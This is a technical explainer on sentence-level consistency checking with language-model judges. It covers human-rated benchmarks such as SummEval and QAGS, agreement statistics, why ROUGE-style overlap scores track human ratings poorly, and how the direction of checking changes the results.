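# Checking Consistency Sentence by Sentence with Language-Model Judges, and How the Scores Compare with Human Ratings

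## What a consistency check compares, and how people rate the same texts

A consistency check tests whether one text supports everything that another text states. Researchers mostly apply such checks to the output of language models, comparing a summary with the article it condenses, an answer with the documents behind it, or two answers to the same question. People can check consistency by reading, but that is slow and expensive, so there is a large literature on automatic checks. An automatic check is useful only if its scores are close to the judgments of careful readers. Showing this requires texts that people have already rated and a statistic that measures how closely the scores match those ratings.

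A consistency check compares a candidate, the text being examined, with a reference, the text it has to agree with. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use the terms this way in *DCR-CONSISTENCY*, which presents DCR, a method that judges a candidate one sentence at a time. This usage can mislead because in much of the field a "reference" is a gold-standard text that a person wrote or validated, as Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) define it in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*. In the broader sense, the reference may be a news article, an expert's answer or a second machine-generated response, and nobody needs to have validated it.

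### Consistent, true and equivalent

A summary is consistent if its source text supports everything it says, and factual if what it says is true. Suppose an article states that water has a smell and that it boils at 100 degrees Celsius. The summary "Water has a smell" is consistent with the article but false, while "Water is odorless" is true but inconsistent. (This example adapts one from *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of errors in machine-written summaries.) People use the word "hallucination" for both kinds of failure, which is a good reason to be careful with it.

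Semantic equivalence is stricter than consistency because it requires two texts to mean the same thing, so that each supports the other. "Water has a smell" is not equivalent to the article because it leaves out the boiling point, but that omission does not make it inconsistent. Writers sometimes confuse the two. Cui and colleagues, for example, formally state their goal as measuring semantic equivalence, but their instructions to the model allow a summary to omit material from the article.

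Consistency and factuality often differ in practice. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had people read the output of several summarization systems, and the readers found substantial unsupported content in every system's summaries. But Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, found that much of the content that readers could not infer from the source was true, and sometimes useful as background.

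Most consistency research still counts such true additions as errors. *TRUE* (2022), a survey that put eleven human-labelled datasets into one format, requires a text to be faithful to its source whether or not the source is right. The stated reason is that people's judgments of truth depend on what they know and believe, whereas comparing two given texts is a well-defined task. As a result, the check misses errors that a text repeats from its source. Cui and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method, under the heading "Garbage in, Garbage Out".

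### Two kinds of automatic checker

An LLM judge is a large language model that receives the texts and an instruction, then writes a grade or a label, often with reasons. An entailment model is trained for a narrower task, natural language inference. It takes a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if it conflicts with the premise, and "neutral" if it does neither. With the water article as the premise, "Water is odorless" is a contradiction and "Water freezes at 0 degrees" is neutral. Both sentences fail a consistency check because the article doesn't support them.

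Checkers also differ in how much text they judge at a time. Whole-text judging produces one verdict or rating for the entire candidate. Sentence-level judging checks each candidate sentence separately against the entire reference and gives each a verdict. Claim-level judging splits sentences into single statements of fact and checks each one. For example, "Water has a smell and freezes at 0 degrees" is one sentence but contains two claims, and the article supports only the first.

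### Summaries that people have rated

The most commonly used set of ratings is *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020). It covers 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had written of 100 articles, picked at random from the test portion of CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news stories. Eight people scored each summary from 1 to 5 on consistency, coherence, fluency and relevance. Three were experts who had written about summarization for conferences or a thesis, and five were crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. *SummEval* defines a consistent summary as one that "contains only statements that are entailed by the source document", and raters had to mark down invented facts.

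Fabbri and colleagues averaged the experts' marks and the crowd's marks separately and found a correlation of about zero between them. One summary in their examples is factually correct but contains the phrase "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd gave it 3.2 and 2.8, apparently mistaking clumsy wording for factual error. Fabbri and colleagues therefore used only the expert marks when they tested automatic metrics, and the labels in *TRUE* are also based on those marks.

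So for most purposes, the human ratings in SummEval are those of three experts. On Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, the experts first reached only 0.41, a little below the crowd workers' 0.49. They reached 0.71 after a second round, in which they reviewed marks that differed by more than two points and could see what the others had given. Some of that gain surely came from correcting slips, but some probably came from the experts moving towards each other's marks.

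QAGS came about differently. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, proposed a metric of that name and collected human judgments to test it, and later researchers use the judgments as a benchmark in their own right. There are two parts:

- QAGS-CNN has 235 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, all by one system from 2018. (Cui and colleagues count 236.)
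- QAGS-XSUM has 239 summaries by BART, a model from 2019, which its users had further trained on XSUM. The makers of XSUM took the first sentence of each news article as its summary and the remainder as the source.

Three crowd workers checked each summary. They saw the whole article and one summary sentence at a time, and judged each sentence consistent or inconsistent with the article. Wang and colleagues took the majority vote on each sentence and then averaged over the sentences. If most workers judge the first two sentences of a three-sentence summary consistent and the third inconsistent, the summary's score is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or about 0.67. An XSUM summary is typically a single sentence, so its score is usually 0 or 1.

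The human scores in QAGS are therefore sentence-level scores, built in much the same way as those of automatic methods that split a text into sentences. In SummEval, people rated the whole summary. A sentence-level method may thus have some advantage on QAGS-CNN simply because its scores have the same form as the human ones.

Wang and colleagues told workers to mark ungrammatical sentences as inconsistent, which goes beyond the definition above. They also put the original first sentence back at the top of each XSUM article before showing it to workers, because XSUM summaries often contain facts, such as first names, that the rest of the article lacks. A judge that receives the article without that sentence is checking against a different text from the one the workers used. Agreement among the workers was moderate on the CNN part, with an alpha of 0.51, and only fair on the XSUM part, at 0.34.

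All these summaries come from systems much older than today's models. Those in SummEval date from 2017 to 2019. Wang and colleagues note that systems trained on CNN/DailyMail commonly fuse two sentences from the article into one, sometimes wrongly. Ito and colleagues observe that errors have become subtler as systems have improved. A judge that catches the old errors may still miss the new ones, which is why there are newer collections such as *FaithBench*, whose summaries come from large language models of about 2024.

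### Pairs of paraphrases

Two further datasets test for sameness of meaning. Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which the question-and-answer site Quora released in 2017, has 404,290 labelled pairs of questions, of which 36.92% are labelled "duplicate", according to *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset* (2019). *Contextualizing the Limits of Model & Evaluation Dataset Curation* (2023) reports a search that found no detailed account of how the pairs were labelled, and Quora itself attached a disclaimer about label quality. Cui and colleagues test on the first 5,000 training pairs.

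PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) is a harder set with better documentation. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built it from pairs of sentences that share nearly all their words but may differ in meaning, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". They made the pairs by swapping words within a sentence and by translating sentences into German and back. Five people judged whether each pair was a paraphrase, and Zhang and colleagues kept only the pairs on which at least four agreed. The full set has 108,463 pairs. Cui and colleagues report results on "the PAWS development set", and the examples they print are questions, which suggests they used the 677 development pairs from Quora rather than the 8,000 from Wikipedia.

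Paraphrase labels do not always match consistency labels, because a sentence that repeats only half of its source is consistent with it but is not a paraphrase. *TRUE* acknowledges this problem with its use of PAWS, but argues that the non-paraphrases there usually contradict each other, so the two labels mostly coincide. This argument works less well for QQP, where the negative pairs are mainly related questions. Questions do not assert anything, so "consistent" can only mean "asks the same thing".

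### Measuring agreement

Take four summaries with these invented scores:

| Summary | Human rating | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1.00 |
| B | 4 | 0.50 |
| C | 3 | 0.75 |
| D | 1 | 0.00 |

Pearson's correlation r measures how close the points come to a straight line. With x for the judge's scores, y for the human ratings, and x̄ and ȳ for their means,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

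It runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Here it is 0.89.

Spearman's ρ looks only at order. It replaces each score by its rank, with tied scores sharing the average of their ranks, and then computes Pearson's correlation on the ranks. Where there are no ties this reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of item i and n is the number of items. The judge has B and C the wrong way round, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.80.

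Kendall's τ counts pairs. Four summaries make six pairs. The judge orders five of them as the humans do (concordant pairs, C) and one the other way (a discordant pair, D), so τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Ratings on a five-point scale produce many ties, and the usual variant, τ-b, allows for them:

τ-b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + Tₓ)(C + D + Tᵧ)]

where Tₓ is the number of pairs tied only on the judge's scores and Tᵧ the number tied only on the human ratings.

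The same four summaries thus give 0.89, 0.80 or 0.67, depending on the coefficient. A Kendall figure of 0.67 doesn't indicate weaker agreement than a Spearman figure of 0.80, so columns of a results table that report different coefficients can't be compared with each other. When both sets of scores take only two values, as with a yes-or-no judge on QAGS-XSUM, the three coefficients are equal.

Other statistics suit yes-or-no human labels. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen consistent candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one, with ties counting half. The curve plots the share of targets that a check catches against its false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because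 computing it doesn't require choosing a cut-off, although using a method in practice does.

Balanced accuracy applies once a cut-off turns the judge's scores into labels. It is the average of the share of consistent candidates that the judge labels correctly and the share of inconsistent candidates that it labels correctly. Plain accuracy can be misleading when most candidates have the same label. For example, *TRUE* counts a SummEval summary as consistent only if all three experts gave it a 5, and 81.6% of the summaries pass. A judge that always answers "consistent" would have 81.6% accuracy on that set but only 50% balanced accuracy.

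Cohen's kappa compares two sets of labels and corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed share of matching labels and pₑ the share to expect if the two labellers worked independently, each with their own mix of labels. Suppose a judge and a person each call 80% of summaries consistent. By chance they would match on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they in fact match on 84%, kappa is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5, which sounds a good deal less impressive than 84%.

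### Within one article, or over all summaries at once

Computing a correlation on SummEval also requires choosing how to group the scores. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the options. At the "input level", one correlates the judge's scores with the human ratings across the 16 summaries of each of the 100 articles, then averages the 100 coefficients. At the "global level", one computes a single coefficient across all 1,600 summaries.

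The within-article and pooled correlations can differ widely. If a judge lowers its scores for every summary of a long article by the same amount, whatever the summary's quality, the pooled correlation drops but the within-article correlation does not change. A judge that can identify the articles that summarizers tend to get wrong, but cannot tell a good summary of a given article from a bad one, may have a fairly high pooled correlation and a within-article correlation near zero. The within-article correlation is the relevant one for choosing among several summaries of one text, and the pooled correlation for setting a single threshold for many different texts. If all 16 summaries of an article have the same human rating, the article's correlation is undefined, and the analyst has to drop it or fill in a value.

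Another option is system-level correlation, which averages each system's scores over all articles and then correlates the 16 averages. It suits comparisons between systems but provides little evidence about whether a judge can be trusted on a particular summary.

Published names for these choices are unreliable. In *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) report "summary-level" correlations on SummEval, where the term normally means the within-article average, and Cui and colleagues follow their setting. Wang and colleagues also call their QAGS correlations "summary-level", but each part of QAGS has summaries from only one system, so there is nothing to correlate within an article and the correlations must be pooled.

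Gao and colleagues tested how much the choice of coefficient and grouping matters, using 32 automatic metrics on 30 sets of human ratings. On SummEval, changing either one always altered the ranking of the metrics, and changing the grouping altered it more. They also split the rated material in half at random, ranked the metrics on each half, and computed Kendall's τ between the two rankings. Pooled Pearson correlation gave the most repeatable ranking, with an average τ of 0.774, compared with 0.739 for within-article Kendall and 0.486 for system-level Kendall. Repeatability alone does not make pooled Pearson the right choice for every purpose, but the low system-level figure is a reason to distrust small differences between metrics at that level, where SummEval has only 16 data points.

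## Why word-overlap scores agree poorly with human ratings

Before language models could act as judges, the usual automatic check was to count the words that two texts have in common. BLEU appeared in 2002 for machine translation, and Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE, the best-known family of such scores for summaries, in 2004. Both are cheap, fast and repeatable. They were dominant for a long time, and Zhong and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that more than 60% of recent papers on text generation relied only on them. Yet they agree poorly with human ratings of consistency, for several separate reasons, and newer scores that fix one of these problems often leave the others.

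### How ROUGE works

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the candidate and the reference have in common, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words. If a word occurs twice in one text and once in the other, it counts as one match. Precision P is the number of matches divided by the number of n-grams in the candidate, and recall R is the number of matches divided by the number in the reference. Researchers usually report F1, which combines the two:

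F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2 × matches / (n-grams in candidate + n-grams in reference)

ROUGE-L is calculated like ROUGE-1, except that it replaces the number of matches with the length of the longest common subsequence. This is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. BLEU is a similar metric based on precision, usually for n-grams of one to four words, with a deduction for candidates that are too short.

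Two pairs of questions from the appendix of Cui and colleagues show how word-overlap scores can go wrong. The first comes from PAWS, the set of word-scrambled sentence pairs. The reference is "What were the major effects of the cambodia earthquake and how do these effects ..." The candidate is the same except that "cambodia" and "Iquique" are swapped, which makes it a different question and puts the Cambodian earthquake in 1877.

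The two questions contain the same 21 words, so ROUGE-1 is 1.0. ROUGE-2 is also 1.0 because both names stand between "the" and "earthquake", so both questions contain "the cambodia", "cambodia earthquake", "the Iquique" and "Iquique earthquake", along with the other 16 word pairs. ROUGE-L is 19/21, or 0.90, because the longest common subsequence leaves out the two names. Even among three-word runs, 15 of 19 match.

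The second pair comes from QQP, the Quora question pairs. The reference is "How do I read and find my YouTube comments?" and the candidate is "How can I see all my YouTube comments?" Most readers would say these questions mean the same thing. The reference has nine words, the candidate has eight, and five match ("how", "I", "my", "YouTube" and "comments"). So P = 5/8, R = 5/9 and ROUGE-1 is 10/17, or 0.59. The candidate has seven pairs of adjacent words and the reference has eight, but only two match ("my YouTube" and "YouTube comments"), so ROUGE-2 is 4/15, or 0.27. The five matching words are in the same order in both questions, so ROUGE-L is also 0.59.

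All three scores are therefore higher for the earthquake pair, which has different meanings, than for the YouTube pair, which has the same meaning, so no cut-off on any of them would accept only the YouTube pair.

### Four things that a word count misses

The same calculation on some other short examples gives these scores:

| Difference between the texts | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Same meaning? |
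|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cambodia" and "Iquique" change places | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | No |
| "Canada" becomes "Japan" in a 29-word question | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | No |
| "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" gains a "not" | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.93 | No |
| "24 episodes" becomes "23 episodes" | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | No |
| Reworded question about YouTube comments | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.59 | Yes |

The earthquake pair is a problem of word order. Who did what to whom often depends on order alone, which ROUGE-1 does not measure. ROUGE-2 measures order only between adjacent words. ROUGE-L measures it across the whole text, but swapping two words lowers the score only slightly, because only those two words drop out of the match.

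Negation and numbers are a different problem because the words do change, but only slightly compared with the effect on the meaning. The Vancouver example is from Wang and colleagues, who point out that n-gram scores weight every n-gram equally, so a "not" counts as much as a "the", even if a few n-grams carry most of the meaning. Ito and colleagues raise the same objection to methods that compare only keywords, since a text can mention all the right objects and still be wrong because of one negation.

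Paraphrase causes errors in the opposite direction. Replacing "see" with "read" lowers a word-overlap score as much as replacing it with "earthquake", so a faithful rewording loses as many points as a made-up detail. A system that copies will outscore one that rephrases, even if both are accurate.

Averaging makes these problems worse as texts get longer. If two texts of n words differ in one word, ROUGE-1 is (n − 1)/n, which is 0.90 for ten words and 0.98 for fifty, although the error is just as serious in both. Human raters don't usually average errors this way. In QAGS, raters could rightly fail a whole sentence for one wrong name.

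### Softer matching

BERTScore deals with paraphrase. It uses BERT, a language model from 2018, to turn each word (or piece of a word) into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word and on its context. It then pairs every word in one text with the most similar word in the other. With x for the embeddings of the m candidate words and y for those of the n reference words,

P = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

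R = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point the same way. F1 follows as before. Wang and colleagues describe the result as a soft version of F1 on single words. "See" can now earn most of a point for matching "read".

However, soft matching can make BERTScore less sensitive to factual errors. "Canada" and "Japan" appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings are likely similar, and replacing one with the other may lower the score less than it does under ROUGE. Word order has some influence because an embedding depends on the neighbouring words, but if two names swap places, each can still match the same name in the other text. BERTScore is also still an average over words.

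BARTScore doesn't match words at all. It uses BART, a model that generates text, and asks how probable the candidate would be as BART's output, given the other text:

BARTScore = (1/m) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, source)

Here xₜ is the t-th word of the candidate. The score runs from minus infinity to 0, and higher is better. It depends on word order because the probability of each word depends on the words before it, and a sensible paraphrase can have a fairly high probability. But a summary can be probable without being supported by the source. In a hypothetical 20-word summary, a false name that lowers the probability of one word from 0.5 to 0.05 reduces the score by ln(10)/20, or 0.115. Harmless rewording that halves the probability of four words reduces it by 4 × ln(2)/20, or 0.139, so the accurate rewording scores lower than the version with the false name.

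### Comparing with the wrong text

Better matching can't help much if the score compares a summary with a different text from the one the human raters used. The experts in SummEval rated a summary's consistency with the article, but ROUGE and BERTScore traditionally compare it with a human-written summary. A summary with an invented fact will still score well if the rest of its wording is close to the human-written one, and a summary will lose points for a true statement that the human writer left out. Ito and colleagues note that such scores depend heavily on the number and quality of the human-written texts, because there are usually many acceptable ways to convey the same information.

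The published SummEval figures mix the two set-ups. Zhong and colleagues computed ROUGE and BERTScore by comparing each summary with a human-written one, using only the first where a dataset had several. For BARTScore's consistency figure, they compared each summary with the article. BARTScore's lead in that table therefore comes partly from using the article, which is the better text for checking consistency, but we can't tell from the table how much of the lead this explains.

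The experts' ratings of relevance support this explanation. ROUGE-1 has a Spearman correlation of 0.326 with those ratings, which measure whether a summary picks out the important material, but only 0.160 with the experts' ratings of consistency. For BERTScore, the figures are 0.312 and 0.110. A human-written summary is decent evidence of what was important in the article, but much weaker evidence of everything the article says.

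For QAGS, it is less clear which text the summaries were compared with. Wang and colleagues, who collected the ratings, reported a Pearson correlation of 0.177 for ROUGE-2 on the CNN part, and they describe ROUGE as a comparison with a human-written text. Zhong and colleagues later reported 0.459 for what should be the same summaries and ratings, as did Cui and colleagues. Neither of the later papers specifies the comparison text, but it was probably the article. One hint is that ROUGE-1 does better than ROUGE-2 in the original results (0.287 against 0.177) and worse in the later ones (0.338 against 0.459). A long article contains most common words, so single-word matches with it mean little, while matching word pairs are a sign of copying.

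### Agreement on the rated datasets

These are the main results for the older scores. The first two columns show AUROC for telling paraphrases from non-paraphrases, and the others show Spearman correlations with human ratings.

| Score | QQP | PAWS | SummEval consistency | QAGS-CNN | QAGS-XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.707 | 0.527 | – | – | – |
| ROUGE-2 | – | – | 0.187 | 0.418 | 0.083 |
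| ROUGE-L | 0.740 | 0.536 | 0.115 | 0.324 | −0.011 |
| BERTScore | 0.777 | 0.693 | 0.110 | 0.505 | 0.008 |
| BARTScore | – | – | 0.382 | 0.680 | 0.159 |

On ordinary Quora questions, word overlap is a reasonable guide because people who ask the same thing tend to use the same words. On PAWS, which was designed to defeat overlap scores, ROUGE-L and BLEU are close to guessing. This shows that overlap scores can miss differences in meaning, but not how often they do so in real texts. BERTScore's 0.693 suggests that contextual embeddings pick up some of the effect of word order. CharacTER, which measures the editing needed to turn one text into the other, scores 0.650 without any embeddings.

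The SummEval correlations are low partly because most of those summaries have full marks for consistency, so the ratings vary little. That can't be the whole explanation, because UniEval, a model that Zhong and colleagues trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a text's quality, reaches 0.446 on the same ratings. BERTScore uses more sophisticated matching than ROUGE but does slightly worse here than either version of it, as one would expect if the comparison text is the main problem.

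### Why copying helps

The steepest fall in the table is from QAGS-CNN to QAGS-XSUM. ROUGE-2 drops from 0.418 to 0.083, and BARTScore from 0.680 to 0.159.

Summaries in the CNN/DailyMail tradition take much of their wording straight from the article. A sentence copied whole is consistent almost by definition, and Wang and colleagues told their workers to mark copied sentences as consistent. Errors appear when the system departs from the article's wording, for example by fusing two sentences wrongly. Overlap with the article measures how much the system copied. Because copying tends to go along with consistency, the score is useful even though it doesn't measure support directly.

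XSUM summaries often use words that the article doesn't contain. This is true of both accurate and inaccurate summaries, so a low overlap score is almost no help in telling them apart.

Some of the fall probably has other causes. The workers agreed with each other less on the XSUM part, and they saw an opening sentence that may have been missing from the text used to compute the automatic scores. But UniEval falls only from 0.662 to 0.488 on the same two sets of ratings, so noisy ratings can't explain a drop to nearly zero. BARTScore may have an extra disadvantage because BART also generated the XSUM summaries, and BART tends to produce wording to which it assigns high probability, even when that wording is wrong.

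Summary length also affects the score when the reference is a whole article. If a 50-word summary takes all its words from a 700-word article, its ROUGE-1 F1 is 100/750, or 0.13, because recall is low. An equally faithful 100-word summary would get 0.25. Precision avoids this problem and is the more sensible choice for checking a short text against a long one.

### Hallucination detection in 2025

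ROUGE has stayed in use longer in research on hallucination detectors, which try to predict whether a model's answer is wrong without access to the right answer. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers were wrong. Many have labeled an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score against a stored answer is below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines this practice on three question-answering datasets, with answers from two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

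The most frequent error in its analysis is counting a correct answer as a hallucination because it is longer than the stored answer. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model gives a 12-word sentence ending in "1813", and the stored answer is "1813". Recall is 1 but precision is 1/12, so the score is 2/13, or about 0.15. A correct answer of n words scores 2/(n + 1) against a one-word stored answer, which is below the 0.3 cutoff for any answer of six or more words. The wrong answer "23 episodes" passes with a score of 0.5 against "24 episodes".

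Three people labelled 200 of Mistral's answers, from a sample that the researchers chose to bring out conflicts between ROUGE and an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini. ROUGE had a precision of 0.401 and a recall of 0.957 in finding wrong answers. The judge had the same recall and a precision of 0.736. These figures fit the following counts exactly:

| | Flagged as wrong | Really wrong | Right answers flagged by mistake |
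|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L below 0.3 | 167 | 67 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91 | 67 | 24 |

People judged 130 of the 200 answers right, and ROUGE rejected 100 of those. Cohen's kappa with the human labels is 0.14 for ROUGE and 0.72 for the judge. ROUGE would probably agree better with people on a random sample, but it shows the same bias on the full datasets. On NQ-Open, a set of real search questions, Mistral's accuracy was 7.8% according to ROUGE and 39.0% according to the judge. When the researchers added five examples of short answers to the prompt, Mistral answered more briefly. The shorter answers raised its accuracy under ROUGE to 20.9%, while its accuracy under the judge fell slightly to 35.8%.

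Errors in the labels distort the measured performance of detectors. A simple detector based on perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned its own words lower probability, had an AUROC of 0.852 on Mistral's NQ-Open answers with ROUGE's labels and 0.584 with the judge's. (The paper calls this a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower figure; as a share of the original 0.852, the drop is 31%.) Using answer length as the detector gave 0.934 with ROUGE's labels and 0.634 with the judge's, so a detector could score very well against ROUGE's labels by picking out long answers.

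### Where overlap is still useful

In the same study, ROUGE ranked the short answers quite well when compared with the judge's labels without a fixed cut-off. Its average AUROC was 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral, ahead of BERTScore's 0.769 and 0.730. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the 0.3 cut-off and from answers of uneven length. For short answers in a fixed format, such as names or dates, overlap with a stored answer remains a sensible measure, especially after someone has checked the cut-off on a few dozen examples.

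A high score is also more informative than a low one. In the sample of 200, ROUGE passed only 33 answers, but people judged 30 of them right. One could accept the answers that ROUGE passes and send only the rest to a judge or a person, provided that a separate rule compares the numbers. Without that rule, an answer with a wrong number, such as "23 episodes", could be accepted.

For longer texts, precision against the source is a good measure of how much a system copies. ROUGE against human-written summaries can still help compare how well systems select the right material, where it correlates modestly with expert ratings. ROUGE also gives the same score every time for the same texts, so a sudden change after a software update is a reliable sign that the output has changed. Someone still has to read the output to find out whether it got better or worse.

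## Deciding which text is checked against which

A consistency check begins with a choice of two texts, and of which one to treat as the candidate. The choice affects the score because the usual check is lopsided: the candidate may leave out anything in the reference, but it may not add anything. Take two short texts about the Sydney Harbour Bridge:

- Text A: "Construction of the bridge started on 28 July 1923. Work on the arch began on 26 October 1928."
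- Text B: "Construction of the bridge started on 28 July 1923."

The score is the share of candidate sentences that the reference supports. If B is the candidate, A supports its one sentence, so B scores 1/1, or 1.0. If A is the candidate, B supports the sentence about 1923 but doesn't mention the arch, so A scores 1/2, or 0.5.

Running the check both ways helps to show how the texts differ. Here are the scores for four versions of B:

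| Version of B | B against A | A against B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords both sentences | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Leaves out the arch | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Keeps both sentences and adds "The bridge opened in 1932" | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| Dates the arch to 1930 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Checking B against A measures precision, and checking A against B measures recall. An omission from B lowers only recall, and an unsupported addition lowers only precision. A contradiction lowers both, as does replacing the arch sentence with one about the opening, so someone has to read the verdicts to tell these cases apart.

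Some methods use a symmetric measure instead. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, compares two responses by dividing the number of claims they share by the number of distinct claims in both. The version that leaves out the arch scores 1/2 whichever text comes first. A candidate that leaves out the arch sentence therefore gets the same score as one that adds it to a reference without it, so the measure is a poor choice if only one of these counts as an error.

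Checking both ways roughly doubles the work. It is worth doing when the two texts should have the same content, as with a paraphrase, a translation, or a rewritten policy that must keep all the old rules. It is also worth doing when an answer must cover every point in a reference answer.

### Three common pairings

The direction is easy to choose for a summary and its source article. The summary is the candidate and the article is the reference. Nearly every sentence of the article would fail the reverse check, because a summary leaves most of the article out.

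The direction is harder to choose when comparing an answer with a reference answer. *Divide-Conquer-Reasoning for Consistency Evaluation and Automatic Improvement of Large Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the DCR paper, includes a prompt for this case. The prompt calls the reference the "true answer" and the candidate the "attempt answer", and it allows the attempt to omit material. This makes sense if the reference is long and the user needed only part of it, but it makes less sense if the reference is a list of steps and the attempt skips one.

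Cui and colleagues used the same prompt for paraphrases, where it fits badly. They took the first question of each Quora pair as the reference and the second as the candidate. One reference in their examples is about how to change from a student visa to a green card in the US, and how the rules compare with Canada's. A candidate about only the US rules would pass the check even though it isn't a duplicate, but the same pair would fail in the opposite order. Whether two questions are duplicates doesn't depend on their order, so this task needs a check in both directions.

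The remaining pairing is two model-generated responses. The abstract of the DCR preprint describes the method as comparing "two generated responses", and Cui and colleagues suggest simply treating one of them as the reference. However, their experiments compare summaries with articles and questions with questions, so the published agreement with human ratings doesn't measure how well the method works on this pairing. The choice of reference also matters more than their suggestion implies, because a pair will tend to score well when the short response is checked against the long one and badly when the order is reversed.

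### An experiment on what to split

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested how much the direction matters for answers and reference answers. An LLM judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer. It had to label the candidate "supported", "partially supported" or "unsupported", and an answer that was correct but incomplete counted as partially supported. Zhang compared four designs, each of which used a single call to the judge:

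- Splitting the candidate: the judge lists the candidate's claims and checks each against the reference.
- Whole-text judging: the judge follows a rubric that includes correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, with an instruction not to list claims.
- Splitting the reference: the judge lists the reference's claims and checks whether the candidate covers each one.
- Splitting both: the judge makes both lists and does both checks.

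These designs split texts into claims and not sentences, but the question of direction is the same.

The judges were Opus-4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite, plus Sonnet-4.6 for whole-text judging and for splitting the candidate. Zhang took 200 questions from each of three datasets and made two test rows from each question, or 400 rows per dataset. In one row, the candidate was an exact copy of the reference, with the label "supported". The other row depended on the dataset:

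- TruthfulQA has questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. The candidate was one of these wrong answers, with the label "unsupported".
- ASQA has ambiguous questions, with reference answers that cover several readings. The candidate covered the first half of the readings, with the label "partially supported".
- QAMPARI has questions with a list of answers. The candidate was the first half of the list, also with the label "partially supported".

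The ASQA and QAMPARI labels follow from how Zhang built the candidate answers, without human judgment. They measure how much of the reference an answer covers, not whether it is true, so a "partially supported" answer can be entirely true.

This table shows the percentage of rows that each design labelled correctly:

| Dataset and judge | Split candidate | Whole text | Split reference | Split both |
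|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, Opus-4.6 | 77.75 | 85.00 | 97.50 | 90.00 |
| ASQA, GPT-4.1 | 56.50 | 72.00 | 93.25 | 80.25 |
| ASQA, Gemini Flash Lite | 55.00 | 69.75 | 86.75 | 75.50 |
| ASQA, Sonnet-4.6 | 71.50 | 81.00 | – | – |
| QAMPARI, Opus-4.6 | 97.50 | 99.25 | 99.50 | 98.25 |
| QAMPARI, GPT-4.1 | 92.75 | 99.75 | 99.50 | 98.75 |
| QAMPARI, Gemini Flash Lite | 95.25 | 99.25 | 99.75 | 99.25 |
| QAMPARI, Sonnet-4.6 | 96.25 | 99.50 | – | – |
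| TruthfulQA, Opus-4.6 | 97.50 | 97.00 | 98.50 | 98.00 |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 | 97.75 | 96.75 | 97.25 | 98.00 |
| TruthfulQA, Gemini Flash Lite | 96.25 | 93.00 | 95.50 | 96.75 |
| TruthfulQA, Sonnet-4.6 | 97.50 | 94.50 | – | – |

On ASQA, splitting the candidate scored 7.25 to 15.5 points below whole-text judging, while splitting the reference scored 12.5 to 21.25 points above it. All the designs did well on the exact copies, so nearly all of this difference comes from the half-answers. GPT-4.1 recognized 16% of them as partial when it split the candidate, 46.5% when it judged the whole text, and 87% when it split the reference.

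This is probably because a list of the candidate's claims contains only what the candidate includes. If the candidate gives only half the answer but gets that half right, every claim passes and nothing on the list points to the missing half. Zhang considered whether the wording caused this, since the main prompt for splitting the candidate doesn't mention completeness. But a second version that asked for "factual accuracy and completeness" did no better. On a sample of 50 rows, Opus-4.6 got 78% right with either version, compared with 88% to 94% with three versions of the whole-text prompt. Changing the output format or the limit on output length didn't close the gap either.

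The high scores for splitting the reference call for some caution. Zhang made the ASQA half-answers by leaving out half of the reference's short answers, and a judge that splits the reference checks for almost exactly this kind of omission. The result is strong evidence that this design enforces completeness, but not that it is better at telling true answers from false ones.

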